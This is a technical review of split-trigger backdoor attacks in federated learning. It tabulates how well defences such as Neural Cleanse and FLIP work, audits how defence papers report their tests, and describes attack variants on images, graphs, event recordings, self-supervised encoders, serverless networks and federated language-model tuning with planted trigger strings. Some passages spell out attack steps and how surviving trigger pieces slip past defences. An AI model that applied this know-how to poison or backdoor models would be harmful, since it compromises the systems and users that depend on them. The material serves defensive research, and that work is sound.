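Lian and colleagues tested fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse on 30 CIFAR-10 models that four attackers had poisoned, half with the full trigger and half with pieces of it. The server had 100 clean images. For fine-pruning, the server removed channels from the last group of convolutional layers until clean accuracy fell by more than one point, restored the last channel removed, and trained the model for five passes. For Neural Cleanse, it trained the model for five passes on images with the reconstructed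 mark. Before this training, the mark had fooled each model at least 99% of the time. The table gives attack success rates averaged over five seeds, and all columns except the last refer to the full trigger.

| Network and layout | Attackers trained on | Before repair | Fine-pruning | Fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | Best single piece after Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, compact | Full trigger | 87.0% | 85.6% | 86.0% | 20.9% | 1.3% |
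| ResNet-18, compact | One piece each | 86.4% | 85.9% | 86.4% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18, corners | Full trigger | 85.7% | 85.9% | 86.6% | 35.4% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-18, corners | One piece each | 92.7% | 92.3% | 92.7% | 58.4% | 11.2% |
| VGG-11, compact | Full trigger | 81.1% | 83.3% | 83.2% | 27.7% | 5.0% |
| VGG-11, compact | One piece each | 75.4% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 19.0% | 23.3% |

Fine-pruning and fine-tuning left both kinds of backdoor in place and reduced clean accuracy by about five points. On VGG-11, the backdoors became slightly stronger. A hundred images may be too few for these methods, and the experiment included only one configuration of each.

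Neural Cleanse cut the full trigger's success to between 12% and 58% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. No model showed the feared outcome, in which the full trigger stops working but a single piece still works. Lian and colleagues defined this as a success rate below 20% for the full trigger and 50% or more for a single piece. The VGG-11 models came closest. After the repair, their best piece worked on 23.3% of images on average, compared with 19.0% for the full trigger.

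Neural Cleanse worked less well in the corner layout, where the split backdoor kept 58.4% success after the repair and the full-trigger backdoor kept 35.4%. The split backdoor's lead grew from 7.1 points before the repair to 23.0 points after it, and the final lead was between 13.0 and 47.7 points in each of the five seeds. In the compact layout, the repair worked better on the split backdoor than on the full-trigger one.

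The surviving corner backdoor had also become much more dependent on the combination of bars. It worked on 58.4% of images with all four bars but on only 11.2% with the best single bar. The four-weight example suggests how this might happen. Suppose split training has raised each piece's score to 7, for a total of 28, and the repair cuts each score to 2.5. Each piece is then far below the required 8, but the four together still score 10. This doesn't explain why the compact split backdoor was easier to remove, and Lian and colleagues list the resistance of corner pieces as an open question. They tested the repairs on corner pieces with only one network.

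### What a test on the full trigger misses

A defence paper usually reports a single success rate, measured with the full trigger, which can hide differences between models. In the fine-pruned ResNet-18 models with the compact layout, the full trigger worked on about 86% of images whether the attackers had trained on the whole pattern or on pieces. The best single bar worked on 20.4% of images when they had trained on the whole pattern and 70.5% when they had trained on pieces. An attacker could exploit the model trained on pieces with a mark of six pixels instead of 24, and a filter that blocks images carrying the full pattern might let the smaller mark through.

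Testing only the pieces would be just as misleading. After Neural Cleanse, the corner backdoor seems almost harmless when each bar is tested alone, but it works on most images when the attacker uses all four bars together.

Published tests of DBA do not check for this. Lian and colleagues audited fifteen papers, eleven proposing defences and four proposing attacks, and none of them reports the success rate of a single piece, with or without a defence.

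"Robust against DBA" also means different things in different papers. The tests of Robust Learning Rate used four DBA attackers among 40 clients. The tests of FedGame used six among ten, with every client joining every round. The tests of FedREDefense used 28 among 100, also with every client joining every round, and each attacker tripled its update. Of the 15 papers, only FedREDefense reports whether DBA's updates were scaled. Lian and colleagues picked the papers by hand, starting from the defences and attacks that others most often use for comparison, so the proportions may differ across the wider literature.

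### A checklist for reading a defence paper

Lian and colleagues used these gaps to list what researchers should report when they test a multi-client backdoor. The table applies the list to FLIP, whose paper describes its experiments in enough detail to check.

| What to look for | Why it matters | In the FLIP paper |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers in each round | More attackers make a stronger attack, whatever the trigger | Yes, four of ten |
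| Poisoning budget, and how the compared attacks match | One attack may simply spend more | Partly: poisoned images per batch, passes and learning rates, but no matched attacks |
| The full trigger in the hands of the same clients, with the same layout | Isolates the effect of splitting | No |
| Position of the pieces and length of the attackers' training | Either can reverse a result | Passes and several trigger sizes, but no other layout |
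| Success of single pieces and combinations | Reveals what the model learned | No |
| Success after rounds with only honest clients | Separates persistence from continued poisoning | Not for the repeated attack, whose attackers never leave |
| Clean accuracy next to every success rate | Exposes a broken model | Yes |
| Share of malicious updates the defence accepts | Shows what a filter did | All, since FLIP rejects no updates |
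| Success of pieces under the defence | Reveals a surviving fragment | No |

They also ask for comparisons with strong single-client attacks and for results from each seed, because split-trigger attacks often either work or fail completely, and an average hides this.

On this reading, FLIP's results are good evidence that honest clients can suppress a backdoor while 40% of the participants keep poisoning, which is a demanding test. They are weak evidence about split triggers. Nobody has yet measured whether a single bar survives FLIP, or whether FLIP's search for small marks does any better than Neural Cleanse on trigger pieces in the corners.

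AlignIns, from 2025, is the newest defence among the fifteen papers and omits more of the items on the list. As mentioned earlier, it does not state participation or include a whole-trigger attack. The audit also found no statement of whether the attackers scaled their updates and no test of single pieces of the trigger.

Some of these gaps would take little compute to fill. Testing all 15 combinations of four pieces requires no new training, only more test images for an existing model. Running the matching whole-trigger attack takes more compute because the researchers have to retrain the shared model for every setting they report.

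## Does the attack work with other triggers, data and networks?

Split-trigger attacks have worked in settings well beyond the white bars on photographs and the loan records in the 2020 paper. Researchers have split triggers in graphs and in recordings over time, and attacked models that learn without labels and networks with no server. Nobody seems to have tested a split trigger on text.

Few of these extensions show whether splitting the trigger helps. Nine of the attacks below come from the nineteen studies in which Lian and colleagues found no comparison between a split trigger and the full trigger used by the same attackers. Three papers do report results close to this comparison.

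| Setting | What one attacker holds | Where the pieces come together | Full trigger with the same attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractal patterns on images | A rotated copy of almost the whole pattern | In one fixed area of the image | Apparently, in one side test |
| Graphs | A small subgraph | In one test graph | No |
| Event-camera recordings | The trigger during one slice of time | In one complete recording | No |
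| Images without labels | One block of the pattern | In the attackers' own merged model, then on the test image | Probably, in one side test |
| Text for language models | Nothing has been split | | |
| Networks without a server | One block of the pattern | In models that neighbours average | Probably |

### Patterns computed from a formula, an image or the model

A small piece of a trigger is hard to learn, which is why the small networks in the 2026 experiments needed longer training. Wang, Shen and Lam (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Threats*, tried to avoid this problem with the Koch curve, a fractal, which is a shape whose parts look like the whole. The curve starts as a straight line. Two sides of a small triangle replace the middle third, giving four segments, each a third as long as the original line. The same step is then repeated on every segment, again and again. Each quarter of the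 finished curve is a copy of the whole at a third of the size, so an attacker who held one quarter would still have the complete shape.

The attackers blend the fractal pattern faintly into a fixed area of the picture and rotate its parts by random angles. The rotations blur the fractal's regular spacing, which a detector could otherwise pick up. They are large in the first 30% of training, shrink until 70%, and are very small after that.

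In a simulation with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, the fractal attack reached 92.3% success on CIFAR-10 with 1,120 poisoned images, while DBA reached 78.5% with 1,795. The exact difference in poisoned images is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues elsewhere report that the fractal attack used 1,250 images for 92.3% success and 1,120 for 90%. Detectors also flagged the fractal attack less often than DBA. FoolsGold's detection rate, for example, was 8.7% for the fractal attack and 29.5% for DBA.

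This attack probably doesn't split its trigger, though. In the printed algorithm, each attacker builds its "sub-trigger" by slightly rotating all four small copies of the curve and joining them. Without the rotation, the four copies would form the complete curve again. The paper also mentions 16 sub-triggers, but ten attackers holding one each would cover only ten of them.

In one side test, the attackers used the fractal without any rotation. If the experiments followed the algorithm, this was a whole-trigger attack by the same ten clients. It reached 95.1% success, compared with 92.3% for the full method, but its detection rate was 41.2% instead of 12.3%. The rotations therefore seem to hide the attack while weakening it slightly, and the lead over DBA may come from giving every attacker the whole pattern.

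The theory in the paper doesn't establish that fractal pieces are much stronger. Wang and colleagues assume that cutting an ordinary trigger into n pieces leaves each piece with at most 1/n^0.8 of the original strength, and that a fractal loses less. The advantage of a fractal piece over an ordinary one is then

n^(0.8 × (1 − 1/D))

where D is the fractal dimension, a measure of how densely the curve fills the plane. For the Koch curve D is about 1.26, so with n = 16 the advantage is about 1.6, but they report 2.3. They also multiply the fractal's strength by a correction factor, which they put at about 0.95. Their own formula for it gives 0.69, which would reduce the advantage to about 1.1.

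In a related attack from *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), every attacker adds the same fractal pattern instead of one part of a split trigger, so the attack is distributed only in the sense that several clients carry it out. The attack uses the clients whose models respond most strongly to the fractal compared with an ordinary trigger. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, it succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 68.3% without this way of choosing clients and 72.5% with an ordinary fixed trigger.

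To reach 85% success, the attackers needed to poison 5% of the data on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, whose layers have shortcut connections, but about 12% on ViT-Base, which uses attention to relate all parts of an image to one another. A success rate measured on one type of network may therefore not hold on another.

Choosing the best clients may be hard in practice. The attacker must be able to take over any client it chooses, and the published method relies on the server to hand out the images used to measure each client's response, which an honest server would have no reason to do.

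The 94.5% success rate on CIFAR-10 given in that paper's conclusion belongs to a different attack, FDBA (fine-grained distributed backdoor attack), which the same group published separately in 2026. FDBA builds its triggers from noise and the outlines of objects in the image, separates the colour channels, and aligns the attackers' updates with one another. The group also gives a success rate of 93.8% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Both results are with less than 5% of the data poisoned. The attackers control 10% of the clients, but according to Lian and colleagues the FDBA paper does not state how many of them join each round or how long the backdoor lasts after they leave.

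Two other attacks of this kind are even harder to assess. DynamicTriggers (2024) computes a trigger from each image's edges and cuts it into four parts. Its paper gives a ratio of one malicious client to 100 honest ones but not the number of clients. A 2025 attack adapts its pieces to the density of the data. Six of 120 clients are selected per round, and at most 5% of those selected can be malicious. That is less than one client, so the attackers could not deliver several pieces in a round.

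Gong, Chen and colleagues (2022) fit the trigger to the model instead of to the image. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* lists a method of this kind as a "coordinated-trigger" attack. What seems to be the same attack appears in *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023), with these steps:

1. The attacker picks the target class and finds a sensitive neuron by comparing the neurons' connecting weights and how often they activate.
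2. It adjusts the local trigger patterns until they excite that neuron as much as possible.
3. Each malicious client trains only the layers from that neuron to the output.

If the pieces all activate the same neuron, their effects would combine inside the network wherever the pieces sit in the image. The distance between pieces could then matter less, but each piece could also work alone. Lian and colleagues mention the attack but do not include it in their review of comparisons.

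### Subgraphs

In a split-trigger attack on a graph neural network, each malicious client inserts its own small subgraph into some of its training graphs, and at test time the attacker inserts all the subgraphs into one graph.

Xu, Koffas and Picek (2024) extended the earlier graph experiments of Xu and colleagues. They used two or three attackers among five clients and varied the number of clients on one dataset. They again found that one subgraph can work as well as the full set of subgraphs.

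An attacker who needs only one subgraph at test time has to alter the graph less. But we can't tell much from this about whether splitting the trigger made the backdoor stronger, because the comparison was between one attacker with the full trigger and two or three with pieces of it.

In the graph attack by Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), the attackers optimise the trigger's shape and its place in the graph. The usual test had 40 clients, eight of them malicious, and the server selected 20 per round, so an average round included four attackers. The malicious clients inserted triggers into half of their training graphs and attacked for 200 rounds, or 400 on a dataset of Reddit discussions. The study can't show what splitting adds to an optimised trigger, because both the trigger's shape and its place change.

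Yang and colleagues also developed a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It divides a test graph into subgraphs, classifies each one, and chooses the label with the most votes. The guarantee comes from limiting how many votes a trigger can change. If each connection belongs to only one subgraph, a trigger of five added connections can alter at most five subgraphs. In the worst case, all five switch from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by ten votes. The trigger therefore cannot change the label if the winner led by more than ten.

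CRFL's guarantee for images shrinks as more attackers join, because it limits how far poisoning can shift the model. A voting guarantee limits how much a trigger can affect the trained model's prediction on one input, so it doesn't depend on how many clients planted the backdoor or whether they split the trigger. It does depend on the trigger's size, and the combined trigger is larger than any of its pieces. It also doesn't guarantee that the predicted label was correct without the trigger.

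Some "distributed" graph attacks do not poison training. NI-GDBA (2025), for example, learns how to disturb the test graphs so that a cleanly trained federated model misclassifies them. Lian and colleagues exclude it for this reason, and a defence that looks for poisoned updates would not detect it.

### Slices of time

Event cameras record changes in brightness at each pixel, producing a stream of events instead of a series of full pictures. Spiking neural networks suit these recordings because their neurons build up charge over time and send a pulse when it crosses a threshold. Attackers can also divide a trigger across the length of the recording. Each attacker shows the trigger only during its own slice, and the full trigger covers all the slices.

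Abad, Picek and Urbieta (2024) tested the attack on event-camera versions of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, and on recordings of hand gestures. Lian and colleagues list settings with 10, 25 and 50 devices, of which 10%, 50% or all took part in each round. Some tests had two attackers and others had four or eight, and the main tests used a poisoning ratio of 0.1.

The backdoor could disappear if the server selected the attackers only early in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found the same for ordinary backdoors on images, which suggests this weakness comes from the timing of the updates, not from how the attackers divide the trigger.

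In principle, a neuron that accumulates charge could add up the evidence from successive slices, much as the four-weight model does with four bars. Single slices might then become effective triggers if the attack lasts long enough. The experiments do not settle this, since Lian and colleagues do not report success rates for single slices. They also report no whole-trigger attack by the same number of devices and no measurements taken after the attackers had left.

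### Images without labels

Every attack described so far relabels poisoned images, but many models first learn from unlabelled data. In self-supervised learning, a network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation. One common method makes two randomly altered versions of each image and trains the encoder to give them similar representations, and different images dissimilar ones. Someone then trains a small classifier on top of the encoder with labelled data. When clients train the encoder together, an attacker has no labels to change.

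An attacker can change the representations instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ADCA*, who are a different group from the designers of the fractal attack, have each malicious client train its encoder f to make the following sum as large as possible:

similarity(f(x with the client's piece), f(target image)) + 0.8 × similarity(f(target image), g(target image))

Here x is an ordinary image and g is the current shared encoder. The first term moves triggered images towards the target class, and the second keeps the target's own representation where it was. Another term keeps the representations of clean images close to those of the shared encoder. A classifier later trained on the encoder then assigns triggered images to the target class.

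The attackers also merge their own models every round. A method called attention gives more weight to updates that more closely match the other attackers' updates and the shared model. Each attacker starts the next round from the merged malicious model instead of the server's. Honest updates therefore dilute the backdoor less, but the attackers must exchange updates every round, which DBA doesn't require.

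The experiments had 25 clients, five of them malicious, and the server selected ten per round for 25 rounds. The table compares the attack success rates of ADCA, DBA, and two attacks that use one common full trigger, BadEncoder and BADFSS.

| Encoder trained on → classifier trained on | BadEncoder, full trigger | BADFSS, full trigger | DBA, split trigger | ADCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 64.4% | 72.5% | 63.8% | 96.6% |
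| CIFAR-10 → traffic signs | 62.8% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 96.1% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 71.0% | 61.8% | 65.3% | 94.9% |
| STL-10 → traffic signs | 65.9% | 60.3% | 56.3% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 63.2% | 64.6% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-100 → traffic signs | 61.5% | 62.6% | 60.5% | 91.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that distributed triggers do better than common ones. Their table supports this for ADCA but not for the plain split, DBA, which did worse than BadEncoder in all six rows and worse than BADFSS in four. These attacks also train the encoder in different ways, so the gaps don't measure the effect of splitting.

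A side test comes closer. The complete ADCA method reached 96.3% success. According to the paper's table, success fell to 87.2% when attackers merged their malicious models without splitting the trigger, and to 69.6% when they split the trigger without merging. The paper's text reverses the last two figures.

The table's version seems more likely, because a split trigger without merging is close to DBA, which scored between 56% and 65%. In that case, splitting added about 9 points and merging about 27. Whether the attackers without a split all used the full trigger is not stated in the paper. If they did, the comparison is between equal numbers of attackers, and it favours splitting. This is a single result, with no reported spread between runs.

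Success dropped sharply here when the attackers put one piece in each corner of the image, as in the 2020 result but not in the CIFAR-10 runs by Lian and colleagues. Like Xie and colleagues, Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that a convolutional network can't connect distant pieces. They tested only the split trigger in the corners, so it is unknown whether the full trigger would have failed there too. Moving the whole pattern from a corner to the centre made little difference, whereas on MNIST in 2020 it almost destroyed the backdoor. Wang and colleagues suggest that a trigger blends in almost anywhere on colourful, textured images.

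Four of the five defences tested left the attack's success rate between 85% and 93%. EmInspector, which compares the representations that clients' encoders produce, lowered it to between 45% and 51%. That is still far too high for safe use, but it suggests that this attack is easier to detect in representations than in the updates that FLAME and FLTrust examine.

### How far does the evidence on text go?

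Backdoor attacks work on federated language models, but the evidence is for full triggers rather than triggers split across clients. In instruction tuning, clients train a pretrained language model on questions paired with good answers. They usually train only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and send that to the server.

In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied an attacker who controls no clients but publishes poisoned text, which honest clients unknowingly include in their training data. The poisoned examples are spread over clients, but the trigger is not split. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or inserted strings such as "cf" and "tq".

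The experiments used ten clients, two models with seven billion parameters each (Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B), and two sets of factual questions. With 10% of the training data poisoned and spread across the clients, the attack succeeded between 92.8% and 99.5% of the time. With 2% poisoned, it still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

With the poisoning ratio fixed at 10%, attack success rose from less than 1% to more than 60% as the share of affected clients rose from 10% to 40%, or from one client to four. The ratio seems to refer to each affected client's data, in which case the total amount of poison also quadrupled. This is the text equivalent of adding attackers who all use the full trigger, and the effect is in the same direction as in the image experiments.

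Zhao and colleagues explain the effect as a signal that adds up. Updates from affected clients share a component that points in the direction of the backdoor. They measure the strength of this component with a ratio:

[squared length of the shared update along the backdoor direction] / [squared length of the rest of the update]

In their measurements, the ratio rises quickly early in training, peaks, and then falls as the model learns the backdoor and the affected clients' updates add less to it. They estimate the backdoor direction from the difference between the average updates of affected and clean clients. Researchers can compute this difference when they know which clients are affected, but a server doesn't have that information.

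The abstract overstates the paper's results by calling current defences "fundamentally ineffective". Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept the attack's success close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected. They failed once affected clients were in the majority, but neither was designed for that situation. A third defence, FoundationFL, did not stop the backdoor even when a smaller share of clients was affected.

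None of this shows what would happen if one client trained on "cf", another on "mn" and a third on "bb", and the attacker then put all three strings in one prompt. Lian and colleagues list text triggers split between clients as an open problem. *FedGraph*, a defence from October 2026, also describes backdoors in the federated tuning of language models as underexplored, and its tests adapt existing data-poisoning attacks.

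Huang and colleagues found that a model with two-word triggers had to be trained on incomplete triggers paired with correct answers before it responded only to both words together. Clients that each train on one string would provide no such examples, so each string might well become a trigger on its own. This prediction is based on a centrally trained model, and nobody has tested it with federated clients.

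### Networks without a server

Decentralised federated learning has no server. Each client trains its own model and averages it with its neighbours' models. The effect of a trigger piece must therefore spread from neighbour to neighbour, and it weakens on the way.

When clients in a ring average models only with their neighbours, honest training has many rounds to wear down an attacker's change before it spreads. In a ring of 40 clients, each client replaces its model with the average of its own and its two neighbours' models. If one attacker changes its model, each neighbour has a third of that change after one round. A client five steps away receives nothing until the fifth round, when it gets 1/3^5, or 1/243. More arrives later, and without further training every client would eventually have 1/40 of the change. A server that averaged all 40 models would give every client that share in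 one round.

The *DBA-DFL* experiments confirmed that position matters. On CIFAR-10, the split attack did much worse when the attackers were bunched together in the network than when they were evenly spaced. Attackers usually can't choose their position and may know only their immediate neighbours, so the *DBA-DFL* method first lets them work out how far apart they are:

1. Each attacker picks an image that belongs to none of the classes, such as a shark for CIFAR-10, and trains its model to give it a fixed label, such as "ship".
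2. The other attackers watch how quickly their own models start to call the shark a ship. The farther away they are, the longer this takes and the weaker the effect is.
3. A small network, trained beforehand on simulated systems, turns these curves into estimated distances.
4. The attackers form groups of near neighbours. Each group splits the full trigger among its members and reassigns the pieces at random in every round.

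Every part of the network then has all the pieces of the trigger nearby. The test had 40 clients, including ten attackers in three groups. The table shows attack success on the ring under two training methods, Swift and DSGD. It covers training without a defence and with two defences that each client ran for itself, FLIP and FedGame. FedGame gives suspicious models less weight.

| Training method and defence | Plain split (DBA) | Full trigger | Split within groups |
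|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | 65.6% | 78.2% | 80.1% |
| Swift with FLIP | 43.1% | 69.9% | 78.3% |
| Swift with FedGame | 58.7% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| DSGD | 71.2% | 76.4% | 83.1% |
| DSGD with FLIP | 67.9% | 68.8% | 78.7% |
| DSGD with FedGame | 64.6% | 64.7% | 80.5% |

The full trigger beat the plain split in every row, though by only 0.1 points in one. All three attacks used the same total number of trigger pixels. The paper's introduction says the baseline gave all the attackers the same full trigger, which implies that ten clients used it, but the experimental section does not state this. Lian and colleagues do not count the result as a comparison with the same attackers. If it is one, it agrees with their own finding that a plain split gains nothing over the full trigger.

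Splitting the trigger within groups worked better than either the full trigger or the plain split. Without a defence, it beat the full trigger by 1.9 points on Swift and 6.7 on DSGD, and the margin was larger when clients ran FLIP or FedGame. Part of the advantage may come from the size of the pieces. If the plain split divided the trigger among all ten attackers, each would have about a tenth of it, while each attacker in a group of three or four would have about a third. A test with evenly spaced attackers and pieces of equal size would separate the effect of piece size from that of grouping.

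The number of groups had a moderate effect on the attack's success. On the ring with Swift, success was 78.9% with two groups, 80.1% with three, 81.8% with four and 75.2% with five. With five groups, each pair of attackers would share one trigger, and success was slightly lower than with the full trigger. The attackers therefore have to choose the number of groups without knowing which is best.

Finding the distances took about nine minutes for 40 clients, while training took three hours. The experiments don't show how long the backdoor lasts once the attackers leave. This matters more without a server, because honest neighbours could keep averaging the backdoor away at different speeds in different parts of the network.
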